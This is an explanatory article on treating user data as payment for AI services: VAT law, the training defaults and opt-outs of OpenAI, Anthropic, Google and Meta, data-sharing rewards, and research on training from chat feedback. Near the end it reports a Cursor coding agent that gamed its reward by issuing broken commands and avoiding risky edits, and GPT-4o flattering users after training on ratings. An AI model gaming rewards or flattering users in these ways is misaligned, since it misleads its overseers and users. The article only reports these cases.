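# User data as payment for AI services: tax, valuation and the economics of training

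## What does it mean to pay for an AI service with data?

Many AI services cost their users little or no money. The companies that run them collect user data and train later models on part of it. Tax authorities, courts and economists have begun to ask whether that data is a payment and, if so, what it is worth. Much of the argument concerns value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses in the European Union collect on the goods and services they supply, but consumer law and data protection law are also relevant.

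A person using the free tier of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, might ask for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, find the draft too stiff, ask for a friendlier one and give the second version a thumbs-up. (A free tier is a version of a service with no money price, often with limits on use.) According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on such conversations unless the user opts out by changing a setting that allows it by default. Even after she opts out, rating a response lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation. The exchange about the boiler may later be included in a training set with a great many others.

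The user got two drafts of a letter, which OpenAI used some computing power to produce. OpenAI got a realistic request, a failed answer, a remark about what was wrong with it, a successful answer, and permission to use all of these. The user paid no money and still has her letter. She may have given up some privacy, and the rating took her a second or two. Nobody set a price for the exchange, and neither side could easily name one.

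### What interaction data contains

Interaction data consists of the prompts, replies, ratings, edits, retries and records of agents' work that a user's activity leaves with an AI service. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files and running programs, so its record can hold much more than a chat does. OpenAI has a separate setting for whether it may train on the "full environments" in which its coding agent, Codex, works.

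Some of this data is feedback, which researchers divide into explicit and implicit. A thumbs-up is explicit because the user means it as a judgement. Copying a reply is implicit, because the user only wants the text and the company infers that she liked it. Such inferences are unreliable. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a reply but doesn't copy it, so the absence of a signal doesn't prove dislike. Some replies are also more likely than others to prompt a reaction, which skews the data further.

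Users also give feedback by carrying on the conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two collections of chat logs, partly because asking users directly can disrupt them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how common it is by having a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% were further attempts at the same request in which the user clarified or corrected something, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, corrections and clarifications made up 83% of what users wrote. These shares come from an automatic classifier and from older models, and the researchers expect them to change a good deal. Still,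 they suggest that users give feedback far more often by asking for changes than by offering praise.

Much interaction data is also personal data, which in EU law means information relating to an identifiable person. The boiler letter qualifies because it contains a name and an address, but an agent's log of a test run on public code may not relate to anyone. Data protection law covers only personal data, though a company can benefit from both kinds.

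### Where the data enters training

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then shape how it behaves (post-training). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three primary sources of information for this work: the public internet, third-party partners, and a group made up of users, human trainers and researchers. Developers can use data from users in several ways during post-training and the testing that goes with it.

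The simplest is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good replies, and training makes similar replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. A chat log can supply the request in such an example and sometimes the reply. The second boiler letter, which the user approved, could be used as one of these replies.

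Preference data records which of several model outputs a person preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the quality of replies. Some apps collect comparisons by showing users two replies side by side. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures and learns from which one the user picks. Ordinary conversation can also yield comparisons. Jin and colleagues took messages in which a user had asked for something better, had a model rewrite its earlier reply accordingly, and recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. They then trained on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected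 one without using a reward model's score as the training target.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score can come from a reward model, a check that the answer is correct, or users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using a reward signal that included ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI said that several changes probably contributed, and that the ratings likely amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. More feedback can therefore make a model worse, which makes it difficult to value feedback by the item.

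The loop can also run fast. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor tracks how users respond to its model's work, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up. The company distils billions of tokens (small pieces of text that models process) into reward signals and can ship a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

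Evaluating a model does not require changing its weights. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests that used about 1.3 million past conversations from users who allow model improvement. Researchers removed an older model's reply from each conversation and had a newer model write another. They then counted how often unwanted behaviour appeared, to forecast how often it would appear after release. OpenAI benefited from the conversations without training on them in this exercise, so a charge that applied only to training would miss this use.

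### Advertising and training

The tax disputes so far concern social networks, which earn most of their money from advertising to identified users. Advertisers want to reach particular sorts of people, so the network records what each user clicks on and how long she pauses over a post, and ties this to her account. Model training mostly uses data in aggregate. If someone asks a chatbot which running shoes suit a sore knee, an advertiser wants to know that this person may buy shoes this week, whereas the developer wants to know whether the answer was good, for which the person's name is almost no help.

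Anthropic separates a thumbs rating and its conversation from the user's ID before using them, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI states that it uses training data to develop a model's abilities, not to build profiles of individuals or personalise ads to them. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from live users so noisy that training needed large batches of it to make progress, so one user's reactions would probably have little effect on their own.

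The distinction is not absolute. Jin and colleagues summarised each user's past conversations into a "persona" and trained the model to take it into account, so training can use what a company knows about a particular person. One service can also earn money in both ways. In *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, OpenAI tells users that it does not sell their data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, and refers them to a separate page about ads in ChatGPT.

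A social network can roughly estimate the value of each user's data by dividing its advertising revenue by its number of users. An AI developer has no comparable line in its accounts, because the gain from a chat comes later, through a better product, and depends on what the model has already learned from other people's chats. Reasoning about Facebook therefore doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot that shows no ads.

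### Four senses of "payment"

People who argue about whether users "pay" with data often mean different things by the word. In the loosest sense, a user pays whenever the company benefits economically from their use of the service. Nearly every chat counts as payment by this definition, but so does recommending the product to friends, which few people would call a price.

Payment in a contract is narrower because it requires consideration, which is what one side gives in return for the other side's supply, in money or in kind. When both sides give goods or services and no money changes hands, the exchange is barter, a word the United Kingdom's Competition Appeal Tribunal has used for Facebook. Valentina Sloane, a barrister at Monckton Chambers, quotes the tribunal in *Is VAT due on the 'free' supply of digital platforms?* (2023): "There is no monetary consideration, but there is consideration".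 EU consumer law may be moving the same way. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court proposed that data for commercial use can be a form of payment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). A contract lawyer could argue either way about the boiler letter, because the user accepted terms that allow training but could have switched training off and still asked for her letter.

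According to the European Union's *VAT rules and rates*, businesses generally charge VAT at every stage of the supply chain, up to the sale to the final consumer. Each business deducts the VAT it has paid to its own suppliers and pays the rest to the state, as the Italian revenue agency explains in Agenzia delle Entrate's *General VAT rules and rates*. Suppose an Italian company sells an AI subscription for €100 before tax. At Italy's standard rate of 22%, it charges the customer €122. If it bought €50 of computing power from an Italian supplier, it paid €11 of VAT on that purchase, so it deducts €11 from the €22 and pays the state the other €11. The state receives €22 in all, counting the supplier's share, and the customer bears all of it. Now suppose the company gives the same subscription away, and a tax authority decides, under VAT's own test for payment, that the user's data is consideration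 worth €100. The company still owes €22, less its deduction, but no customer has given it cash to cover the tax.

The €100 here is the taxable amount, the value to which the tax rate applies. In a sale for money, it is normally the price before tax. In a barter, somebody has to work it out, and the European Commission's *Taxable amount in the case of barter transactions* (2025) addresses Italy's request for guidance on how to do so.

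VAT can apply to payment in kind. VATupdate, a tax news site, cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Serebryannay vek*, which called barter and money deals "economically and commercially speaking, two identical situations". EU law requires a direct link between the service and whatever the supplier gets for it. In *Italy's Tax Authorities Target 'Free' Online Services for VAT*, Giuliano and Federici (2025) write that this test requires a legal relationship that binds the two sides to a mutual exchange, and consideration whose value can be expressed in money. Italy's tax authorities say that Meta and X meet the test when they give users access in return for personal data.

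An exchange can pass the contract test and fail the direct-link test. In 2018 the VAT Committee, which advises on how to apply the EU's VAT rules, considered free online services that collect user data. It accepted that the data had economic value but found no direct link, partly because users who supply very different amounts of data all get the same service. Sloane thinks there is plenty of room to dispute that conclusion. She also cites an example of the reverse, *Town and County Factors*, where the Court of Justice found a direct link although the supplier's obligation was not enforceable.

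A person has income in kind, which is a matter for income tax, when she earns goods or services instead of money. If an AI company gives a self-employed translator a €240 subscription for rating 500 replies, most people would call the subscription her pay, and an income tax would normally count it. Because she rates the replies as part of her business, both sides also make a supply in the course of trade, which is barter in the strict VAT sense. The woman with the broken boiler has no such business, although her thumbs-up and one of the translator's ratings could be identical entries in the same training set. The VAT Committee reasoned that private users hand over data to use a service, not to earn income, so they make no taxable supply. This leaves open whether the company makes a taxable supply to them.

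## What do AI companies take from users, and on what terms?

The woman with the broken boiler let OpenAI train on her letter by not changing one setting. If she had written it on an account that her employer pays for, OpenAI would normally have left it out of training. Whether a company trains on what users write depends mainly on the type of account. OpenAI trains on data from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, but it trains on data from its business versions of ChatGPT and its API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own program send requests to a model, only if the organisation opts in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and Google, which makes Gemini, make much the same distinction.

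Consumer terms still apply to people who pay for a subscription. The setting in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the free, Pro and Max plans, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes no exception for subscribers. Many people therefore give both money and data, which makes it harder to treat the data simply as a substitute for a price.

Retention periods vary more than the defaults do. Anthropic lists its periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for developers and businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Developers who use Google's Gemini API have a separate contract, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports that training is off by default for companies that use Gemini through Google Workspace, the office software.

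| Type of product | Company and product | Training on by default? | How to refuse | What refusing costs | How long the company keeps data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, free and paid | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Yes | Change a setting | No function | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Consumer, free and paid | Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user accepts the terms without moving a toggle | Change a setting | No function | Up to 5 years with training on; deleted chats leave storage within 30 days |
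| Consumer, free and paid | Google: Gemini app | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Saved history, most connected apps, the agent feature | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for chats that staff reviewed |
| Developer | OpenAI: API | No | No action needed | Free tokens, where offered | Depends on the customer's data controls |
| Developer | Anthropic: Claude API | No | No action needed | Nothing | 30 days, with exceptions |
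| Developer, unpaid | Google: Gemini API | Yes, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | Move to the paid tier | The paid tier's price | No general period stated |
| Developer, paid | Google: Gemini API | No | No action needed | Nothing | "A limited period", to detect misuse |
| Business | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, Claude for Work, Gemini in Workspace | No | No action needed | Nothing | Varies by product and contract |

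A company may still keep user data when the training column shows "no". Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days on every platform that offers them, for safety work. It can also use consumer chats that its safety systems flag, whatever the user chose, and may train on them the models that enforce its usage rules. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

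Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not state in these documents how many users opt out. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether people who leave training on have agreed to it or never noticed the setting.

### Anthropic's change of default

Until 2025 Anthropic was the exception among the large developers. It trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched training on (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). In August 2025 it announced new terms under which new users would choose at sign-up and existing users would choose in a pop-up window by 28 September, a deadline it later moved to 8 October. After that date, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

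Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. The window's design supports Wheeler's reading. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* (2025) described a big blue "Accept" button that switched training on and a smaller toggle that switched it off. A user who clicked through quickly would have allowed training. Still, every Claude user had to go through this window, whereas a ChatGPT user may never open the menu that holds the equivalent setting.

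The choice also decides how long Anthropic keeps the data. The existing 30-day retention period still applies to users who refuse training. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their chats and coding sessions in its training systems for up to five years, with identifying details removed. The five-year period also applies to feedback, such as a thumbs-up, even from users who refuse training.

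Anthropic applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats, so an old conversation was covered only if the user continued it. Some accounts made the change sound broader. For example, University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) said that Claude was now using "previously private conversations".

If a user switches training off, Anthropic stops using her old and new chats in future training, but does not remove them from training runs already under way or from finished models. The same applies to chats she deletes. If the data counts as a payment, the company can therefore refund only the data it has not yet used for training.

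Anthropic did not offer a lower price or extra features to users who agreed to let it train on their conversations. It said that their data would help make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its detection of harmful content more accurate. Everyone who uses Claude gets these benefits, including those who refuse, so a purely self-interested user has little reason to agree, and the default setting probably matters a good deal as a result. As of July 2026, Anthropic was still telling consumers that they control whether it trains on their conversations, that it does not sell their data and that Claude has no advertising.

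### When refusing has a cost

Google ties training to other Gemini functions. One setting, Keep Activity, controls both whether the Gemini app saves a user's chats and whether Google trains on them. Users who turn it off lose their saved history. Google says Gemini also can no longer reach services including Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify, though phone calls, messages and basic device functions still work. Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that carries out tasks in a web browser, also requires the setting to be on.

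If the tenant wants Gemini to find her landlord's last email and draft a reply, she must let Google train on the exchange. If she only wants the draft, she can paste the email into a temporary chat, which Google does not train on, but Gemini will not save the chat in her history.

A chatbot does not obviously need to train on users' chats in order to save them. *Feature Request*, a paying subscriber's post on Google's developer forum, complains that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the developer of the Grok chatbot) all let users refuse training and still keep their history. That is one customer's account, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms are consistent with it. An assistant that works across someone's email and calendar may well need to store more than a simple chatbot does, but storing a chat for the user's benefit is different from training on it.

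Turning off Google's Keep Activity setting doesn't prevent every use of a user's chats. Google states that the setting does not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. If a user with the setting off sends feedback, she also sends up to the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them, and Google may keep what its staff review for up to three years. Google leaves audio recordings and shared video out of training unless the user opts in, but it uses transcripts of spoken conversations by default.

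Gemini lets people import their chat history from other AI services, and Google uses imported chats on the same terms as Gemini chats, including for training. If the tenant moved from ChatGPT to Gemini and imported her history, both companies could train on the letter about the boiler. She would then have "paid" both with the same exchange, although only ChatGPT wrote the letter.

Developers who don't want their content used have to pay. On its price list for the Gemini API, Google marks the free tier "Yes" and the paid tier "No" on the line "Used to improve our products". As of autumn 2026, the paid tier of Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 per million tokens sent to the model and $3.75 per million tokens it wrote. Both prices double in January 2027. A developer who sends 10 million tokens in a month and gets back 2 million would pay $15 at the 2026 price, or nothing if she stays within the free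 tier's limits and lets Google use the content.

The $15 is not the price of the data alone, because it also pays for higher usage limits, more advanced models and other features. Google's terms for Europe are another reason to doubt that it measures what the data is worth. A developer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK can use the free tier under the paid tier's data terms, so Google gives away the service there without getting training data for it. A developer elsewhere can get similar treatment in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models, by using an account with active billing, even if the use itself is free. Google evidently has other reasons to offer free access, such as attracting developers who may later pay. However, a developer who releases an app to users in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK must use the paid service.

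Meta gives its users less choice. In October 2025 the company announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, to help determine which advertisements and recommendations people see. Fortune (2025) reported that users can opt out only by not using Meta AI. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback among the data collected. Facebook also records what people tell the chatbot about other users, who may never have used it. iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads* (2025) reported that Meta excluded users in the EU, the UK and South Korea, as well as sensitive topics such as religion and health.

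Meta's policy concerns advertising, so it resembles social networks' older bargain with users more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's use of chats for training. It shows that a company can earn money from a chat in the same week, without waiting to train a better model. Google has said that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will tell users if this changes.

### Stated rewards for sharing

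In a few schemes, developers receive a stated amount in return for their data. The largest still open in autumn 2026 was OpenAI's. Under its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some organisations qualify for free daily tokens if they let OpenAI use their API traffic. Organisations in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones. Those in the two lowest tiers get a quarter as much. The organisation's owner has to opt in, the account needs a positive balance, and customers on enterprise or zero-retention terms cannot take part. Participants can leave at any time, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the offer.

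If a developer has used 975,000 of her million free tokens and then sends a request of 30,000, OpenAI bills the whole request at the normal rate, not just the 5,000 tokens over the limit. It still receives the data, because sharing covers all traffic from the projects she has enrolled, including traffic beyond the free allowance. OpenAI offers smaller rewards for other kinds of data. Developers who share their evaluations, which are tests of a model's work, get up to seven free runs a week. Those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a model by scoring its answers, pay less to use the resulting model.

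xAI offered a simpler deal. According to a third-party copy of xAI's *Free Credits Program*, a team that shared its API requests received $150 in credits each month, provided that it had already spent at least $5. Once a team opted in, it could not opt out. Teams in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK could not join. The scheme may no longer exist. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits*, a page from an anonymous tracker of such offers, advised readers in June 2026 to treat it as over unless their own account showed it. That is weak evidence, and it does not come from xAI.

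Anthropic's version covers only Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *About the Development Partner Program* invites organisations to share their coding sessions for training. Anthropic stores the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves, and tells every member that the organisation has joined. In June 2025 Anthropic was offering participants a 30% discount until 31 July 2025, and organisations that left before then lost it. The programme was still open in November 2026, but Anthropic no longer mentioned a discount on the programme's page and described sharing as a way to help improve Claude.

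These companies calculated the reward in three different ways. xAI paid a flat sum, so a team that sent a hundred requests a month earned as much as one that sent a million. OpenAI pays by the token up to a daily limit. Anthropic gave a percentage, so heavy users saved the most. None of the three paid more for more useful data, so a batch of near-identical test requests would have earned as much as an equal volume of difficult work on the same model. The figures show what each company was willing to offer for access to a stream of traffic, but they are a poor guide to the worth of any single conversation. The companies also paid in their own service, which costs them less to provide than the list price suggests.

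The reward also goes to the developer, who often did not write the data. If the tenant asks for her letter in a renters' app that a small firm has built on OpenAI's API, and the firm has joined the sharing scheme, OpenAI gets her request and the firm gets the free tokens. OpenAI requires the firm to confirm that it has the necessary permissions, and asks it not to share sensitive or confidential information. The tenant may benefit if the firm passes on its savings, but the scheme does not require this.

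### Voting arenas

The operator of a voting arena mainly collects users' judgements. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, LMArena. A visitor types a request and receives replies from two unnamed models. After she votes for the reply she prefers, the site reveals the models' names. The operator combines the votes into a public ranking.

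Arena visitors pay nothing, even for models that cost money elsewhere. The operator earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that want to know how people rate a model's answers. Each vote is also ready-made preference data, which developers can use for training as well as testing. An arena user contributes more deliberately than a ChatGPT user, since comparing two replies takes a little work. Few visitors would call it a job, and many come for the free models or out of curiosity.

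### Three kinds of arrangement

Under the first kind of arrangement, users get the same service whether or not they allow training on their data. ChatGPT and Claude for individuals work this way. It is therefore hard to identify anything a user receives in exchange for her data.

Other companies give less service, or charge more, when a user refuses to let them use her data. Google removes functions from the Gemini app and, outside Europe, charges for the Gemini API. Meta AI is the extreme case, because users can keep their chats out of advertising only by giving up the service. The arenas come close, since a visitor who does not want the operator to have her prompts has no reason to use them.

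The third kind offers a stated reward for sharing data, as OpenAI does with its free tokens and as xAI and Anthropic did with credits and a discount. These schemes are the closest to an ordinary sale, and so far the companies have offered them to developers, not consumers.

Whether a company is charging users who refuse to share data or rewarding those who agree depends partly on which price one takes as normal. Google could describe its free API tier as a 100% discount for developers who share their data. OpenAI's scheme is easier to interpret because the same organisation can send the same request to the same model with or without sharing, and the reward is the difference in its bill. Google's two tiers differ in too many other ways for that comparison. The distinction could also matter for tax. The VAT Committee objected that people who supply very different amounts of data all get the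 same service, which applies far better to ChatGPT than to a scheme that gives users one free token for each token they share, up to a limit.

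## How much do chat logs and feedback improve a model?

OpenAI's free tokens are a good deal for the company only if the traffic it gets in return helps it build better models. In most published experiments, training on real conversations has improved models modestly, and in a few it has made them worse. The outcome depends a lot on how carefully researchers filter the conversations.

Companies seldom share recent logs, so academic researchers mostly use two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat gave people free use of OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations, so it is itself an example of data used as payment. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena. According to Liu and colleagues, arena visitors ask shorter questions, mainly to test the models, while WildChat's users bring longer tasks that they want done. Training on users' requests predates both collections.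 In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts from its API customers, and paid workers to write and rank the answers.

### From a log to a training signal

Suppose the tenant's conversation about her boiler reaches a training team. The team first discards chats it should not use and removes personal details, such as the landlord's name and address. It then samples from the rest, because no large company can train on all its traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta drops messages that closely resemble others, limits any one character to 3% of the sample and reserves at least 10% for the openings of conversations. If ten thousand tenants ask for a letter about a boiler, a process like this will discard most of their requests.

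To find feedback, the team usually has a language model check whether each follow-up message comments on the previous reply. "Make it friendlier" counts as feedback, while "now write to my bank" is a new request. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat this way and found that 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin and colleagues' figures for the same collection imply that more than a third of follow-ups clarified or corrected something. Estimates of how much feedback a log contains therefore depend partly on who does the counting. Automatic detectors also miss a lot of feedback. One that Liu and colleagues tested on conversations they had labelled by hand found only 36% of it.

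Some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A developer would not want to teach a model that every pasta recipe should be vegan. The researchers had a model judge which comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it accepted just under half.

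The team can then turn the remaining feedback into preference pairs. In Jin and colleagues' method, a model rewrites the reply that the user disliked, and an existing reward model checks that the rewrite is better. The tenant's stiff letter becomes the rejected reply, and a friendlier one the preferred reply. After training on many pairs like this, the model is more likely to write a friendly letter the first time someone asks.

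Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without the rewrite. They show the model its original reply twice, once with the user's next message and once without, and compare how probable it finds each token:

signal for a token = log (probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model originally gave the word "hereby" in the stiff letter a probability of 20%. When the tenant's request for something friendlier is added to the model's input, the probability drops to 5%. The signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, so training makes "hereby" less likely in future letters of this kind. If the tenant had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly have moved, and training would have changed the model very little.

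Finally, the team compares the new model with the model before training and with one trained on the same requests without the feedback. The team needs the second comparison to measure how much the feedback helped, because training on users' requests alone can improve the model.

### Requests, replies and reactions

A log holds the user's requests, the model's replies and the user's reactions to them. The replies are the least useful part for training. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the replies in a selection of WildChat conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

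Their own method did better. They trained the slightly larger Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points on four other tests. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The earlier researchers had selected roughly 3% of WildChat, so the typical conversation was less useful for training than the gains from the selected ones suggest.

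Two of the 2025 experiments make it possible to separate the value of users' requests from the value of their reactions. Jin and colleagues trained one model on answers rewritten to take account of users' complaints, and another on new answers to the same requests, written without access to the complaints. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison with two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using 20,000 conversations for each version. The table shows their results on WildChat data.

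| Experiment and test | Before training | Trained on new answers, feedback ignored | Trained on new answers, feedback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: wins against ChatGPT's original replies, judged from the user's point of view | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Jin and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench, Mistral | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
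| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, Vicuna | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, Mistral | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

In every row but one, the new answers contributed more than the feedback. Feedback helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks that researchers wrote, but hurt on WildBench, which uses longer and more detailed requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

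The gains from new answers don't come entirely from users, either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers, so the weaker models were mostly learning from it. Jin and colleagues discarded poor rewrites using a reward model that its developers had built from other people's judgements. Training on users' feedback raised scores on their user-based test by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

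Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that results like these understate the value of feedback because AI judges often fail to notice when a reply has improved. They asked models to revise faulty replies with or without the user's comment, and did no training. In 1,000 real cases, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

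The numbers for real cases are shaky because revisions were judged on whether they addressed the user's comment, and only one of the two revisions was written using that comment. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is better for 2,000 cases in which the researchers had deliberately broken a good answer and so knew the right fix. In those cases, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

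Their objection could explain why Liu and colleagues found that a reward model seldom preferred rewrites based on feedback over rewrites from scratch. It explains the drop on WildBench less well, because the judge there scored answers to new questions, so there was no earlier complaint to take into account.

### Gains in live products

A company with many users can run an A/B test, randomly giving some users the old model and others the new one. Meta did this for eight successive versions of its character chatbot between July 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues report that seven of them increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. Users' chats were only part of the training data, since paid annotators also ranked and rewrote replies. Higher engagement does not necessarily mean higher quality, although the models did get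 better at following instructions.

Cursor's results come closer to measuring whether the work was useful. When the company trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Cursor had first tried this on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing a key, so Cursor learns whether each one was accepted without having to ask. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals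 p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79. They would get about as many useful suggestions as before, while the number they reject would fall from 70 to about 49. That makes it easier to concentrate, but the training mostly taught the model when to suggest nothing.

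### The value of arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, estimates how much access to arena data helps a developer. It found that 61.4% of the data went to the makers of proprietary models. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% arena data. Models trained on a larger share of arena data won more often on a test called Arena-Hard. The gain that drew the most attention was 112%.

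In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that this figure does not apply to the arena. LMArena is right, since Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena also pointed out that millions of its user interactions are public, which reduces the advantage of private access. The experiment still shows that a developer can use arena data to do better on questions like those that arena visitors ask. But it is weak evidence of a general improvement, because Arena-Hard was built from arena users' prompts, so arena data should help there more than almost anywhere else.

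### When approval is a poor guide

Users often thank a chatbot for work that has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 runs of up to a year in which very small models did tasks by day and were trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Simulated users reacted to each attempt, and a program interpreted their reactions. In one set of runs, the program mistook polite resignation for success, and three of the five models collapsed. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the best achievable level for two weeks. They then got worse, apparently because the program accepted too few attempts for training.

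The results were worse in a customer service test where customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the task. The program classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Models this small may be unusually fragile. But the tenant has the same problem as those customers, because she can tell whether her letter sounds friendly but probably not whether it gets the law right.

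Users may also complain about replies that were correct, as when a model refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues removed 572 such complaints from their training set of about 186,000 items. The resulting reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% when they left the complaints in. However, it also became less likely to prefer helpful answers to harmless requests. Valuing every item at the average would therefore miss how much these few complaints mattered.

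Even when the feedback is sound, a model can learn to score well without getting better at the task. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

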